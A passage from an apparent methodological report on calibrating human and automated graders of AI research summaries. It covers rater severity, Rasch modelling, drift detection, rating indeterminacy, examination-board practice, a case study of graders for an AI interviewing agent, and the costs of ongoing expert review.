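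Overlap also reveals only differences between raters. If every rater were one point harsher and every report one point better, all the scores would be the same. The team therefore has to pick a reference, such as rater A, and can't learn from the scores whether A or B is right about what a 7 should mean.

A new model version of an automated grader is a new rater. A team that switches versions can link the two by running both on the same batch before the provider withdraws the old one.

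### Severity that depends on the criterion

A single correction per rater may be too crude. Suppose the hospital grades summaries on citations and clarity. B grades 0.2 points lower than A on citations and 1.4 points lower on clarity, an average of 0.8. On A's scale, the June summaries deserve 7.0 for citations and 7.3 for clarity, so citations need more work. B gives them 6.8 and 5.9. Adding 0.8 to both scores makes them 7.6 and 6.7, so the team works on clarity instead.

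The remedy is to estimate severity separately for each criterion. In the interview ratings, reviewers differed most on questions of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and hardly at all on whether the video froze. If the same holds for research reports, raters will differ little on whether a table has a source and a lot on whether a discussion is balanced. Estimating severity by criterion requires more shared reports, because with five raters and eight criteria there are 40 severities to estimate instead of five.

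The many-facet Rasch model, which the psychometrician John Linacre set out in 1989, estimates reports, criteria and raters together. These are its facets. For a yes-or-no verdict, it is

log-odds of a pass = quality of the report − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater.

The odds of a pass are the chance of a pass divided by the chance of a fail, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance. The signs differ from those in the simpler equation, so a harsh rater here has a positive severity. For a report with a quality of 1.5, the chances of a pass are:

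| | Lenient rater (severity 0) | Harsh rater (severity 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Demanding criterion (difficulty 0.5) | 73% | 50% |
| Easy criterion (difficulty −1.5) | 95% | 88% |

The same difference in severity lowers the report's chance of passing by 23 percentage points on the demanding criterion but by only 7 on the easy one, where almost every rater passes it. A model that subtracts a fixed amount from every score can't reproduce this. For a scale with more than two grades, the Rasch model compares each grade with the one below and estimates how hard each step is, so it doesn't assume that moving from 5 to 6 takes the same improvement as moving from 9 to 10.

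The model still needs raters who grade some of the same reports, and in its basic form it assumes that all the criteria reflect one underlying quality. That is a strong assumption for research reports, because a summary can be complete but poorly cited. Users of the model usually look for raters whose grades fit it badly, such as those who pass weak reports and fail strong ones. Such a rater may be careless, or may be an expert who failed a report that most raters passed because it omits an important trial, so a team should ask for the rater's reasons before discarding the grades.

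### When every standard moves together

Suppose all the raters become 0.3 points more lenient between January and June while the agent stays the same. The differences between raters don't change, so overlap between them doesn't reveal the shift, and the model's estimate of the agent's performance rises by 0.3 points. A real improvement of that size with constant raters would produce the same scores. Zhang and Esposito acknowledge this and assume that their reviewers' shared standard did not change.

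To separate the two explanations, a team needs something whose quality it knows independently of the June scores, such as an anchor (an unchanged report graded again). But detecting a shift of 0.3 points at the Duke study's noise level would take about 215 regraded scores, or 43 from each of five experts.

An anchor works only if raters don't recognise it and its merit doesn't change over time. Both assumptions are doubtful for research summaries. An expert who spent an hour on a report may well remember it and repeat the earlier score. The anchor's score will then stay the same even if the expert has become more lenient toward other reports.

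Ageing causes the opposite problem, a shift in scores that does not come from the raters. If researchers publish a large trial of reminders in April, an anchor summary from January is out of date by June, and an expert who lowers its score from 7.0 to 6.5 is applying the same standard as before. Suppose new summaries average 7.0 in both months. A team that attributes the anchor's lower score to harsher grading will add 0.5 points to the June scores and report a false improvement.

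To avoid showing anyone the same report twice, rater A can grade one half of the anchors in January and the other half in June, while B does the reverse. Both raters take part in each month and together grade all the anchors, so differences between the raters and between the halves cancel, and any change in the combined average comes from drift or ageing. To limit ageing, the team can choose questions about a closed period, such as trials published before 2020, or tell raters to judge each report by what the agent could have known in January. That instruction is difficult to follow because experts must ignore what they have learned since.

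A team can avoid using old reports by keeping the January version of the agent and running it on June's questions. Raters then grade new reports from both versions without knowing which is which, so a change in their standard affects both equally. The Duke team recommended this kind of comparison. It requires the old version to remain available, and Zhang and Esposito warn that a provider can change a model without changing its name.

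Anchors suit automated graders better. A model normally keeps no memory between calls, so it won't recognize an anchor it has already graded, and a fixed version without search access can't get information about the April trial. A newer version's training data might cover the trial, and the anchor would then be out of date for that grader too.

Outcomes outside the grading process are a rougher check. The hospital could count how often managers send a summary back with a factual correction. If grades rise and corrections do not fall, a more lenient panel is a plausible explanation. But corrections also depend on how closely managers read. Zhang and Esposito face the same problem with customer complaints, and claim only that complaints can be evidence for the direction of a change, not its size.

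### What averaging removes

More raters per report reduce noise. The Spearman–Brown formula says by how much, starting from the reliability *r* of a single rater, as the intraclass correlation measures it. If *k* raters grade each report and the team averages their scores,

reliability of the average = *k r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*).

With *r* = 0.4, the average of three raters has a reliability of 1.2 / 1.8 = 0.67, and the average of six has a reliability of 2.4 / 3.0 = 0.8. Of every 10 units of variance in one rater's scores, 4 come from differences in quality between reports and 6 from noise. Averaging three raters cuts the noise to 2 units and leaves the 4 units of quality, so quality accounts for 4 / 6 = 0.67 of the variance. Six raters cut the noise to 1 unit, which raises that share to 4 / 5 = 0.8.

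The gains from adding raters diminish quickly. Another six would raise reliability only from 0.8 to 0.89, and reaching 0.9 would take 14 in all. A hospital with a limited budget usually gains more from having a rater grade a new summary than from adding a seventh rater to one that six have already graded.

The formula assumes that raters' errors are independent. Suppose that all raters like polished writing, whether or not the research is sound. Of every 10 units of variation in one rater's scores, 4 come from quality, 2 from polish and 4 from noise. Raters agree about both quality and polish, so a team that estimates reliability from their agreement gets 0.6 for one rater and, using the formula, 0.9 for the average of six. But quality accounts for only 60% of the variation in that average. With a thousand raters it would account for 67%, and polish for almost all the rest.

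A high reliability therefore shows that another panel of similar people would give similar scores, not that the scores measure quality. The same is true of repeated runs of one automated grader. Different models share fewer errors than repeated runs of one model, which may be why Apollo Research found that averaging across models worked better than resampling one. That result comes from coding sessions, and mixing models would probably help less with research reports, where Hwang and colleagues found strongly correlated scores.

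Differences in rater severity can distort the ranking when different raters grade different reports. If the same three people grade everything, a harsh rater lowers every average equally, so the ranking doesn't change. But when each report goes to three people from a larger pool, one that is assigned harsh raters scores lower than it would have with another panel. Correcting for severity before averaging removes this unfairness if the raters have graded enough of the same reports.

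### When more than one grade is right

The rater equation assumes that each report has one true quality, which raters measure imperfectly. But some questions about a report don't have one right answer. For example, the hospital's summary gives one clause to the two trials that found no effect. Asked whether that is enough, a careful expert might say that either "yes" or "no" is reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* traces it to ambiguous instructions, which lack the context that would show what their writer meant, and vague ones, which rest on a poorly defined concept such as "enough".

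Most agreement studies use forced choice, which means that a rater has to pick one option. The alternative is to let raters mark every option they consider reasonable. With the options "yes" and "no", a rater's response set can be "yes" only, "no" only, or both. The first version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), describes how response sets turn into forced choices:

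**O** = **F** (**E** **θ**\*).

Here **θ**\* lists the share of raters who would hold each response set after careful thought. The matrix **E** contains the probabilities of marking a different set by mistake, **F** contains the probabilities of picking each option from a set, and **O** is the resulting distribution of forced choices.

Suppose nobody makes mistakes and, on the question about the two trials, 30% of experts accept only "yes", 20% accept only "no", and 50% accept both. If the last group picks "yes" 80% of the time when forced to choose, the result is 30% + 0.8 × 50% = 70% "yes". If they pick "yes" only 20% of the time, the result is 40%. The majority flips even though nobody's opinion has changed. A panel in which 70% accept only "yes" and 30% accept only "no" would also produce 70% "yes", so we can't tell from the forced choices whether many experts are in doubt or the panel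 is sharply divided.

Guerdan and colleagues prove more generally that, even without rater error, forced choices determine the response sets only if the scale has a separate option for every possible set. Collecting more forced choices doesn't help, because they don't record the missing information.

This matters for choosing an automated grader, because models and people may resolve doubt differently. Suppose the hospital wants to send back every summary for which at least half of its experts consider "serious omission" a reasonable verdict. Among 100 summaries, 20 have a clear omission, 50 clearly have none, and 30 are debatable. Experts accept both verdicts for the debatable ones but, when forced, give the agent the benefit of the doubt. The hospital compares two graders:

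| | Grader X | Grader Y |
|---|---|---|
| View of the 30 debatable summaries | Accepts only "no omission" | Accepts both verdicts |
| Forced choice on those 30 | "No omission" | "Omission" |
| Agreement with experts' forced choices | 100 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Correct decisions on what to send back, using response sets | 70 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The usual test selects grader X, which would miss all 30 debatable summaries. The example is extreme and depends on the hospital's rule. A hospital that sent back only summaries with clear omissions could use either grader. Guerdan and colleagues treat the threshold for sending a summary back as a policy decision, which the team can't make using agreement statistics.

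### How often does forced choice pick the wrong grader?

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. In the worst case, forced-choice validation selected a grader that performed 31% worse than the one selected with response sets. In one example from the paper's code repository, the best grader, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranked fourth under forced choice. The tasks concerned properties such as toxicity, relevance and factuality, not the quality of long research reports.

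The first version of the paper shows in more detail how such a reversal happens. Five models judged whether online comments were toxic, and the researchers compared these judgments with existing human ratings. The data combined "not toxic" and "hard to say" in one option, so some raters who chose it may also have considered "toxic" reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues varied the share who did from 0% to 40%. They scored each model on how often it agreed with the human raters on whether to suppress a comment.

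At 0%, the usual agreement measure correctly selected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which matched 61% of the decisions. At 30%, it still selected Sonnet, which matched 55%, even though Mistral Small matched 84%. So the right choice of grader depended on a number nobody had measured. The researchers argue that 30% is plausible because the answers of the two models closest to the human ratings implied 32% and 44%. This is weak support, because the other three models' answers implied between 4% and 11%. It is safer to conclude that a team can't tell from forced choices alone whether it has the right grader.

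In the same paper's simulations, human mistakes usually disturbed the ranking of graders less than differences in how people and models resolved doubt, even with an error rate of 30%. Mistakes in the human ratings affect the comparison with every candidate grader, so they tend not to change the ranking. They did distort estimates of how common a fault was. The simulations assume that all raters make mistakes at the same rate, which is unlikely on a real panel.

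The most direct remedy is to ask raters for response sets, meaning every verdict they consider reasonable, or to add an option such as "either verdict is reasonable" and tell raters when to use it. In the simulations, one rating per item with such an option was as useful for selecting a grader as three ratings without it. The team can then compare the share of experts who accept each verdict with the share of the grader's repeated runs that accept it, and average the squared differences. If 80% of experts and 60% of runs accept "yes", the squared difference is 0.04.

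A team that already has forced-choice grades doesn't have to start again. According to the code repository, grading about 100 items both ways is enough to estimate the response sets reasonably well. Without those items, the team can vary the assumed share of doubtful raters, as in the toxicity study, and see whether a different grader comes out best. Methods that correct automated grades with a sample of human ones have the same problem if they treat each forced choice as the right answer.

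This advice doesn't necessarily conflict with the results of Sharma and colleagues, who found much lower agreement when graders could choose "partly satisfied". Unlike "either verdict is reasonable", that option describes the report rather than the question. Graders may all agree, for example, that a summary covers two of the three required trials. A lower agreement rate on a scale that lets graders express doubt may also be more accurate, because a forced choice can make shared doubt look like consensus.

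### Error and legitimate difference

The two models can treat the same disagreement in opposite ways. The rater equation treats an expert's consistent harshness on citations as severity, which the team should estimate and remove. Guerdan and colleagues assume equal error rates, so the same difference becomes part of **θ**\*, the range of reasonable opinion that a grader should reproduce. The scores can't show which treatment is right, because that depends on whether the team regards the expert's standard as a personal habit or as a view that its readers might share.

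A rater's reasons often help explain a disagreement. Suppose one of three experts fails the reminder summary. If that expert misread a table, a second look will correct the grade, and averaging the three grades would have reduced the error anyway. If the expert fails a third of all summaries while colleagues fail a tenth, the summaries they graded in common will show that the expert is more severe, and the team can correct for it. If the expert thinks a manager needs cost figures, that is a defensible view of the summary's purpose. The hospital can settle that question by adding costs to the instructions or, if only some readers need them, by reporting two grades.

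Deep experts in the follow-up by Hwang and colleagues tended to choose the label "subjective", which can be too generous. If the third expert failed the summary because it omits a large trial, the other two are missing a fact, so their opinion isn't as good.

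## Records of rating programmes: how panels are kept consistent

Examination boards have dealt with shifting standards for much longer than teams with research agents have. A large board employs hundreds of people to grade essays that have no answer key, and an essay should get the same grade whoever reads it and whenever they read it. Boards have developed a routine of checks to keep grading consistent, and a panel that grades research can use a version of most of them.

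### A scoring season from start to finish

Before scoring begins, senior examiners read a sample of students' answers, agree on a grade for each, and choose benchmarks that show what each grade means. Measurement Incorporated, an American scoring company, uses expert-scored answers that cover the range its raters will see. Raters train on some benchmarks, while others stay hidden for later checks.

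Raters study the training benchmarks along with the examiners' reasons, then take a qualifying test on scripts whose agreed grades they don't know. A short test doesn't reliably screen out weak raters. If raters must match the agreed grade on at least 8 of 10 scripts, a rater who would match on only 70% in the long run still has a 38% chance of passing. With 40 scripts and the same 80% threshold, the chance falls to 11%, but the test takes four times as long.

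Checks therefore continue during scoring. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes the common practice of mixing expert-scored scripts into the raters' ordinary work. Raters don't know which scripts these are, so they grade them as they would any others. If a rater's agreement with the experts falls below a set threshold, the board may retrain or dismiss the rater, or rescore their work.

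Boards also have a second rater grade some or all of the scripts without seeing the first grade, and a senior examiner settles large differences. Boards still need the expert-scored scripts, since two raters can agree because they make the same mistake. Wind (2012), in *Evaluating the quality of ratings in writing assessment*, examined how well measures of agreement and error match direct measures of accuracy. She used 365 essays from a Georgia high school test that 20 working raters and a committee of experts had scored.

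Supervisors also reread a sample of each rater's scripts. They can discuss a doubtful grade the same day, but their approval is weaker evidence than a matching grade from someone who hasn't seen the rater's grade.

A board can also adjust grades statistically after scoring to correct for differences in rater severity. Engelhard, a measurement researcher at Emory University, urges caution about doing this routinely and recommends examining suspect raters' grades one by one. A rater's average grade can show that the rater is harsh, but not whether the rater misread the instructions or is the only one following them.

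In a new year, both the students and the raters have changed. *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking* describes a statewide test of reading and writing that used a rescore of first-year answers to adjust for changes in the raters. Suppose the first-year essays averaged 3.2 originally but average 3.0 when the second-year raters grade them, so the new raters are 0.2 points harsher. If the second-year essays average 3.1, the first-year raters would have given them 3.3, so writing has improved by 0.1 points even though the published average fell by 0.1.

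### How much do trained raters drift?

Raters who pass a qualifying test can still change their standards later in the season. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, analysed the scoring of an American examination in English literature. Some raters' accuracy changed significantly as the scoring progressed, and others began to use the scale's grades differently. Congdon and McQueen's 2000 study of large-scale assessment, which Zhang and Esposito cite, also found that individual raters' severity drifted. Leckie and Baird (2011), in *Rater effects on essay scoring*, analysed such drift along with raters' experience and central tendency, the habit of scoring near the middle of the scale.

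Raters' standards also change from year to year. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination (2020)* followed a large group of raters on a national English examination from 2002 to 2014. Individual raters' severity and consistency were unstable, so predicting them from one year to the next was difficult, though not impossible. A hospital shouldn't assume that a rater who was 0.5 points too harsh last year will be equally harsh this year.

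Changes in individual raters' severity can have only a small combined effect on students' scores. Measurement Incorporated's staff analysed three years of scoring in a multi-state programme, and by the company's account the cumulative effect of changing leniency was less than one point on the reporting scale. The company has an interest in that result, but the result is consistent with individual raters being unstable, because independent changes partly cancel in a large group. If each rater's severity shifts at random with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the average of 100 raters shifts by about 0.05 and the average of five by about 0.22, so a small research panel needs closer monitoring than an examination board.

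Performance can also change within hours. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. In a set of image labels, Mou and colleagues also found nine annotators who passed the official attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten points in the second half of their session. A simple attention check can therefore miss such declines, though these nine cases don't show how common they are.

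Statistical monitoring can also miss changes in raters over time. *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, by Wolfe, Moulder and Myford, reports simulations in which a Rasch model was more likely than not to detect practice or fatigue effects only when they were very large. When monitoring flags nothing, that is therefore weak evidence that raters haven't tired. Short sessions and a random order of reports protect better against fatigue, because it then affects good and bad reports alike.

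### Panels that judge many topics

Examination raters mostly grade answers to the same question, which graders of research summaries rarely do. TREC, a series of search system evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is closer to the grading of research summaries. Its assessors decide which documents are relevant to a topic, and in its classic tasks the person who wrote the topic also judged the documents that the various systems had found for it.

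Ellen Voorhees, who managed TREC, compared how search systems ranked under different assessors' judgments. The assessors disagreed about many documents, but the order of the systems changed little. A strict assessor marks fewer documents as relevant for every system, so strictness largely leaves the ranking unchanged, but it does affect a claim that one system finds 80% of the relevant documents.

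Some machine-translation evaluations handle differences between annotators with a calibration set, a small group of translations that everyone scores in addition to their own share. Rebecca Knowles and Chi-kiu Lo have used such sets to study how annotators vary. Comparing each annotator's scores only with that annotator's own average can hide real differences in quality, and a shared set helps teams avoid this mistake. Suppose rater A's reports average 7.5 and rater B's average 6.5, but both raters give the shared reports an average of 6.0. The matching averages on the shared reports show that A received better reports and that no correction is necessary. Subtracting each rater's own average would erase this one-point difference in quality.

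### An AI interviewer graded every fortnight

Zhang and Esposito document a rating programme for Zara, an AI agent that conducts live video interviews with job applicants for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, the firm's trainers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, about two weeks apart. They completed a nine-part checklist that included conversation structure, latency and audio quality, and the average of the nine scores forms an index. They also gave an overall impression from 1 to 10 and flagged critical failures, such as lost data or a dropped session.

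Reviewer A scored recordings from every batch and worked alone until 21 May. Reviewer B then joined and scored roughly half of each later batch. A third reviewer scored 47 recordings from a single batch. A and B scored different recordings, so comparing their scores assumes that neither received systematically harder interviews.

Within the same batches, B's index scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's. The fortnight a recording came from explained only 1.4% of the variation in scores, and adding the reviewer raised this to 16.2%. The choice of reviewer affected scores much more than anything that happened to the agent between batches.

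B's arrival hid most of the agent's improvement. On 10 August, B scored 43% of the batch, which lowered the average by 0.43 × 0.79, or 0.34 standard deviations. The raw average was 0.13 higher than on 9 May, while the adjusted average was 0.48 higher. After smoothing, the adjusted index rose by 0.53 (standard error 0.07) over the whole period.

The best check on the adjustment is A's own scores, which don't need adjusting. They rose by 0.124 standard deviations a month, compared with 0.102 for the adjusted scores and 0.002 for the raw average. Interviews also improved on individual parts of the checklist. For example, the share that lost a mark for conversation structure fell from 63% to 23%.

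Critical failures followed a different pattern from the index. After adjustment, their rate rose from 2.8% in March to 6.3% in May, then fell to 2.5% by 10 August. The firm's own summary showed 0% for the latest batch, but that batch was incomplete, and a true rate of about 8% could still produce no failures in 35 recordings. B was harsher than A on the checklist but flagged fewer critical failures, so adding a constant to all of B's verdicts would have made the failure rate less accurate.

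The gap between the reviewers also varied, from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations across the nine batches they shared, which is more than chance would explain (p = 0.015). This variation affects the largest jump in the adjusted index, 0.34 standard deviations between 21 May and 1 June, which came just after B joined and isn't explained by any logged release. B was less harsh than usual in those two batches, so the fixed correction of 0.79 was too large and accounts for about 0.08 of the 0.34. A may also have become more lenient after B arrived. The check on A's scores can't rule this out, because greater leniency would raise those scores too.

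### How long does a result stay current?

Once grading stops, uncertainty about the agent grows. Zhang and Esposito estimate that, apart from its three logged releases, the agent's quality moved unpredictably by 0.086 standard deviations in a typical week. If weekly movements are independent, their variances add:

variance after *h* weeks = variance after the last batch + *h* × 0.086².

Their forecasts imply an uncertainty of about 0.05 just after the last batch. After five weeks it grows to √(0.05² + 5 × 0.086²), or 0.20, which equals the largest change they measured around a release. By then the firm could no longer tell whether a change that large had happened.

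The five-week figure is too uncertain for a team with a research agent to adopt as a shelf life. Across the 95% interval for weekly movement, the horizon runs from 1 to 21 weeks. The five-week figure also depends heavily on the late-May jump. When Zhang and Esposito allow for that jump, the estimate of weekly movement falls to zero, although its upper limit is still 0.151. Their finding that an agent's scores can change a lot without any change in the firm's records is more useful.

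The programme's evidence is also limited to one trend for one agent, with effectively two reviewers. The mix of applicants changed during the study, as software jobs rose from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May and fewer applicants came through referrals over the summer. This may explain part of the trend, since different applicants may have different technical problems. Support tickets provide some independent evidence of improvement. Interview-related tickets fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues, but this was because the technical tickets grew while interview tickets stayed roughly level.

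One of the paper's authors, Esposito, is also the firm's chief economist, according to micro1's event page *Decoding the Economics of AI* (2026) and Tech Policy Press. The firm benefits from evidence that its agent is improving and that careful evaluation reveals the improvement. The paper does include unwelcome results, such as the rise in critical failures, and does not claim that the rating programme caused the improvement. An independent analysis of the same ratings would still be useful.

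The problem is probably worse for research summaries than in the interview ratings, because most of the important questions about summaries are questions of degree. On latency, the checklist's clearest question of degree, B scored 1.40 standard deviations lower than A.

### When raters change their minds about the criteria

A programme can keep its raters consistent and still use the wrong checklist. When Micro1 tried out changes to its agent in a separate channel before release, a reviewer's average overall impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10 within weeks, while the nine checklist scores barely moved. The checklist didn't cover what had gone badly wrong, and the firm would have missed the problem without the overall impression. A form for research summaries should therefore include an overall grade and space to explain it.

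Once raters can say what is missing from a rubric, they will want to add it. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift (*Who Validates the Validators?*, 2024). People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out those criteria partly by grading. A hospital's rubric might begin with "mentions the important trials". After 30 summaries, a rater sees one that mentions the right trial but describes the wrong patients, and decides that a mention isn't enough. The rater then grades later summaries more strictly than earlier ones.

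A team can estimate a rater's severity and subtract it from the scores, but a new criterion changes which reports count as good, so it can reverse their order. Raters who revise their criteria privately may also revise them in different directions. *The Annotator Calibration Gap* (2026), a practitioner's essay on tianpan.co that presents no data, describes a dashboard whose average does not show that raters mean different things by "helpful". The essay attributes this to teams that treat the rubric as a one-time training document.

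Giving each rubric a version number, recording it with every grade, and regrading some old outputs when the version changes is better than forbidding revisions, which would preserve the trend but keep a rubric known to be inadequate. Suppose 80% of the January summaries written by a hospital's agent passed under version 1, and 70% of its June summaries pass under version 2. If only 60% of the January summaries pass under version 2, the agent has improved by 10 percentage points despite the lower pass rate. The hospital would need about 170 summaries from each month to distinguish a 10-point improvement from chance, so a small regrade can reveal only large changes.

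WIDA, which tests school pupils' English, replaced its writing rubric in four phases: drafting, internal reviews, reviews by educators, and validation with raters. A hospital needs a less formal process, but it should also try a new rubric on real reports before adopting it. It should choose the wording before comparing the agent's old and new scores, or it may be tempted to pick whichever version shows progress.

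Raters' standards can shift when the mix of reports changes, even if the written criteria stay the same. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), two researchers marked annoying uses of the phrase "rather than" in scientific papers. Most of the second batch came from 2026, but the team kept some uses from 2019 because earlier research had found that people apply a category more or less readily depending on how common it is. As a research agent improves and serious omissions become rare, raters may start to call smaller ones serious, which would keep the agent's score flat. Including a few weak older reports in every batch reminds raters what a serious omission looks like.

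### A new version of the automated grader is a new rater

A new model version has its own severity, so switching an automated grader to one can distort a trend in scores more than a change of staff does. If a five-person panel replaces one member with someone 0.8 points harsher, and everyone grades an equal share of the reports, the average score falls by 0.16 points. An automated grader often scores every report, so a new version that is 0.8 points harsher lowers the average by 0.8 points.

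In a human panel, the members who stay also link one month's scores to the next. When the team replaces an automated grader entirely, no grader carries over, so the team has to run both versions on the same reports and compare their scores on each criterion.

Changing the grader's prompt, examples or rubric has the same effect as changing the model, and the team should handle it in the same way. Unannounced changes to the model by its provider are harder to notice. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* lists such API drift, along with ambiguous rubrics, as a source of inconsistent AI evaluation. Having the grader rescore the anchors every two weeks can reveal this drift.

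If the scores move, experts need to read some of the reports whose scores changed most before anyone decides which version is closer to the intended standard. The team shouldn't immediately adjust the prompt to restore the old average, because the new version may be detecting real faults that the old one missed.

### A fortnightly schedule

The following schedule is an illustration, not a tested standard. The hospital has five raters who can all judge its summaries. Every two weeks it draws 40 new ones at random, and each rater grades 14 reports in random order, without knowing which are old:

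| Part of the batch | Per rater | Total gradings | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 new summaries, one rater each | 6 | 30 | Follow the agent's quality |
| 10 new summaries, two raters each | 4 | 20 | Compare the raters |
| 2 anchors, all five raters | 2 | 10 | Compare the raters and detect a common shift |
| 5 hidden repeats, one for each rater | 1 | 5 | Check raters against their own earlier grades |
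| 5 summaries with a planted fault, one for each rater | 1 | 5 | Check that raters notice known errors |
| Total | 14 | 70 | |

Five raters form ten pairs, and each pair shares one new summary. During the first 12 weeks, the hospital chooses two summaries per fortnight as anchors, and each of these 12 anchors then returns every 12 weeks. A hidden repeat is an ordinary summary that the same rater graded at least 12 weeks earlier, so hidden repeats also begin in the second 12-week period. A colleague plants a fault by changing a figure or deleting an important trial, which provides a known answer without a panel having to agree on a grade first.

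The team reviews the results every 12 weeks because a single fortnight provides too little information. If grades are as noisy as those in the Duke study, with a standard error of 1.6 points, the estimate of how much harsher one rater is than the other four has a standard error of 0.84 points after one fortnight and 0.34 points after six. Two consecutive 12-week estimates must then differ by more than about 1 point for the change to be distinguishable from noise at the 95% level.

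Anchors and hidden repeats together yield 15 regraded scores per fortnight, or 90 in 12 weeks. That is enough to detect a common shift of about 0.5 points in the panel's standard. If the true quality of summaries has a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the smallest detectable improvement in the agent from one period to the next is about 0.6 points, after correcting for any shift in the panel's standard. A hospital that wants to detect smaller improvements needs more gradings or a longer period.

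These signals would trigger action:

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| A rater's severity changes by more than 1 point between periods | Discuss examples with the rater, then correct or regrade the affected scores |
| Regraded scores shift by more than 0.5 points across the panel | Check whether the old summaries are out of date; if not, correct the trend |
| A rater misses three of six planted faults | Find out which faults, retrain the rater and have somebody else reread recent reports |
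| A rater joins | Have the new rater grade all 12 anchors before their grades count |
| The rubric changes | Regrade the anchors and a sample of older summaries under the new version |
| The automated grader's model or prompt changes | Run the old and new versions on the same 40 summaries before switching |

A steady difference in severity doesn't call for retraining, because the team can subtract it. The team also shouldn't remove a rater over one alarm. With five raters, the 1-point rule will flag somebody in roughly one 12-week period out of five even if nobody has changed. The team therefore responds to an alarm by first reading examples.

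The programme also needs someone in charge. Anthropic found it most effective for a dedicated team to run the core infrastructure for its evaluations while subject experts and product teams contributed most of the tasks. In the hospital, one person could keep the anchors, assign the reports and record rubric versions. That person shouldn't also grade, because they would know which reports are old and where the faults are.

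### What changes when every report needs a different expert

The schedule assumes that all five raters can judge all 40 summaries. If one summary is about appointment reminders and the next about hip implants, the examination routine is much less effective. A benchmark summary about reminders that deserves a 7 doesn't help an orthopaedic surgeon judge how many implant studies a 7 requires. A qualifying test has the same problem, because someone who grades reminder summaries well may know nothing about implants.

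Expert-scored reports also become expensive when each can be used to check only a few raters. An examination board can check hundreds of raters against one benchmark, but a benchmark report on hip implants may serve only one rater. Planted faults are easier to reuse across topics if they are general, such as a figure that doesn't match its source. Deliberately leaving out a relevant trial tests only raters who know the field.

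Double grading is the hardest step to replace. The hospital may have just one specialist for a topic, and a second reader from a neighbouring field will grade with less knowledge. If the specialist gives lower grades, this may be because they notice more faults, and a correction for severity would then remove the effect of the expertise the hospital needs.

Dividing the rubric solves part of this problem. All raters can check whether citations support claims and whether the recommendation follows from the evidence, so the team can use overlaps and anchors for those items. Specialists grade omissions and the weighing of studies, and give reasons that a colleague can check. But the latency scores of micro1's reviewers suggest that a specialist's severity on citations is a poor guide to their severity on omissions, so the team can't correct omission grades using a correction worked out from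 citation grades.

To track progress, the hospital can follow TREC and have one specialist per topic compare January's version of the agent with the current one, without knowing which is which. The specialists for the 40 topics don't have to agree on what a 7 means, because each one's severity affects both grades. The comparison can show that the agent has improved, but whether a summary about hip implants is good enough to act on still depends on the one surgeon who graded it.

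## Cost records: what continued human review takes

The hospital's schedule requires 70 gradings every two weeks. Whether five people with other duties can keep that up depends mainly on how long one grading takes.

### Hours and prices for one judgment

In the preference study by Hwang and colleagues, an expert took 45 to 50 minutes to read three reports and rank them. The researchers hired the experts through Upwork, a freelancing platform, and paid them $31 an hour on average, so one ranking cost about $25. With 200 comparisons, each done twice, the study took 300 to 333 hours and cost $9,300 to $10,300. When experts also rated the four qualities separately, a comparison took 90 minutes. Doing the whole study that way would have taken 600 hours and cost $18,600.

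OpenAI recorded longer times for professional work in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which compared documents, spreadsheets and other work by AI models with the work of people in 44 occupations. Graders from the same occupation needed more than an hour per comparison on average, and 109 minutes the first time they graded a given task. At median wages, that first review cost $86, or about $47 an hour. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the real cost was probably higher because they had recruited unusually experienced people. Each model made three attempts at each of 220 tasks, and three people judged each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model, or about 2,000 hours if each took a separate hour.

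Zhang and Esposito report that rater pay for the job-interview agent averaged $7,806 a month over six months. If this covers all 3,521 recordings in their data, including those from tests before release, rating cost about $13 per recording.

These prices depend on how much the graders checked. In the 90-minute comparisons, Hwang and colleagues' experts checked five to eight claims per report against evidence the report supplied. Even if they spent all the additional time on these checks, they had at most three minutes per claim, which is enough to compare a claim with a quoted passage but not to read the study behind it.

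Reading an agent's logs takes much longer. Kirgis and colleagues reportedly spent more than a hundred hours on the logs for two papers. At $47 an hour, that time would cost at least $4,700, about twice what the two agents spent on model use.

Half an hour is a reasonable guess for grading each of the hospital's two-page summaries, since Hwang and colleagues' experts needed that long per report when they rated separate qualities. At that rate, the 70 gradings would take 35 hours every two weeks, or seven hours per rater. At $31 to $47 an hour, they would cost about $28,000 to $43,000 a year.

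Of the 70 gradings, 40 are first grades of new summaries. The other 30 are second grades, anchors, hidden repeats and planted faults, so calibration takes up 43% of the time. Without these 30, a hospital could no longer tell a change in the agent from a change in the raters. A hospital that needs to save money may still want to cut them first, because it would keep getting an average score every two weeks.

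### What a team pays once and what it keeps paying

Writing a rubric is mostly one-off work, but it can take many hours. Sharma and colleagues report more than 2,800 hours of human work on their benchmark, or about 28 hours for each of its 101 prompts and a little over an hour for each rubric item. One expert drafted each prompt and its rubric, a second asked for changes until both were satisfied, and a third made the final adjustments.

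Writing a rubric saves time only if the team uses it often enough. If a rubric lets an automated grader replace half an hour of expert grading per report, a team that spent 28 hours writing one would recover that time after 56 reports on the same question. A hospital that asks each question once would never recover it. With a general list of faults that took four hours to write, the team would recover the time after eight summaries on any topic.

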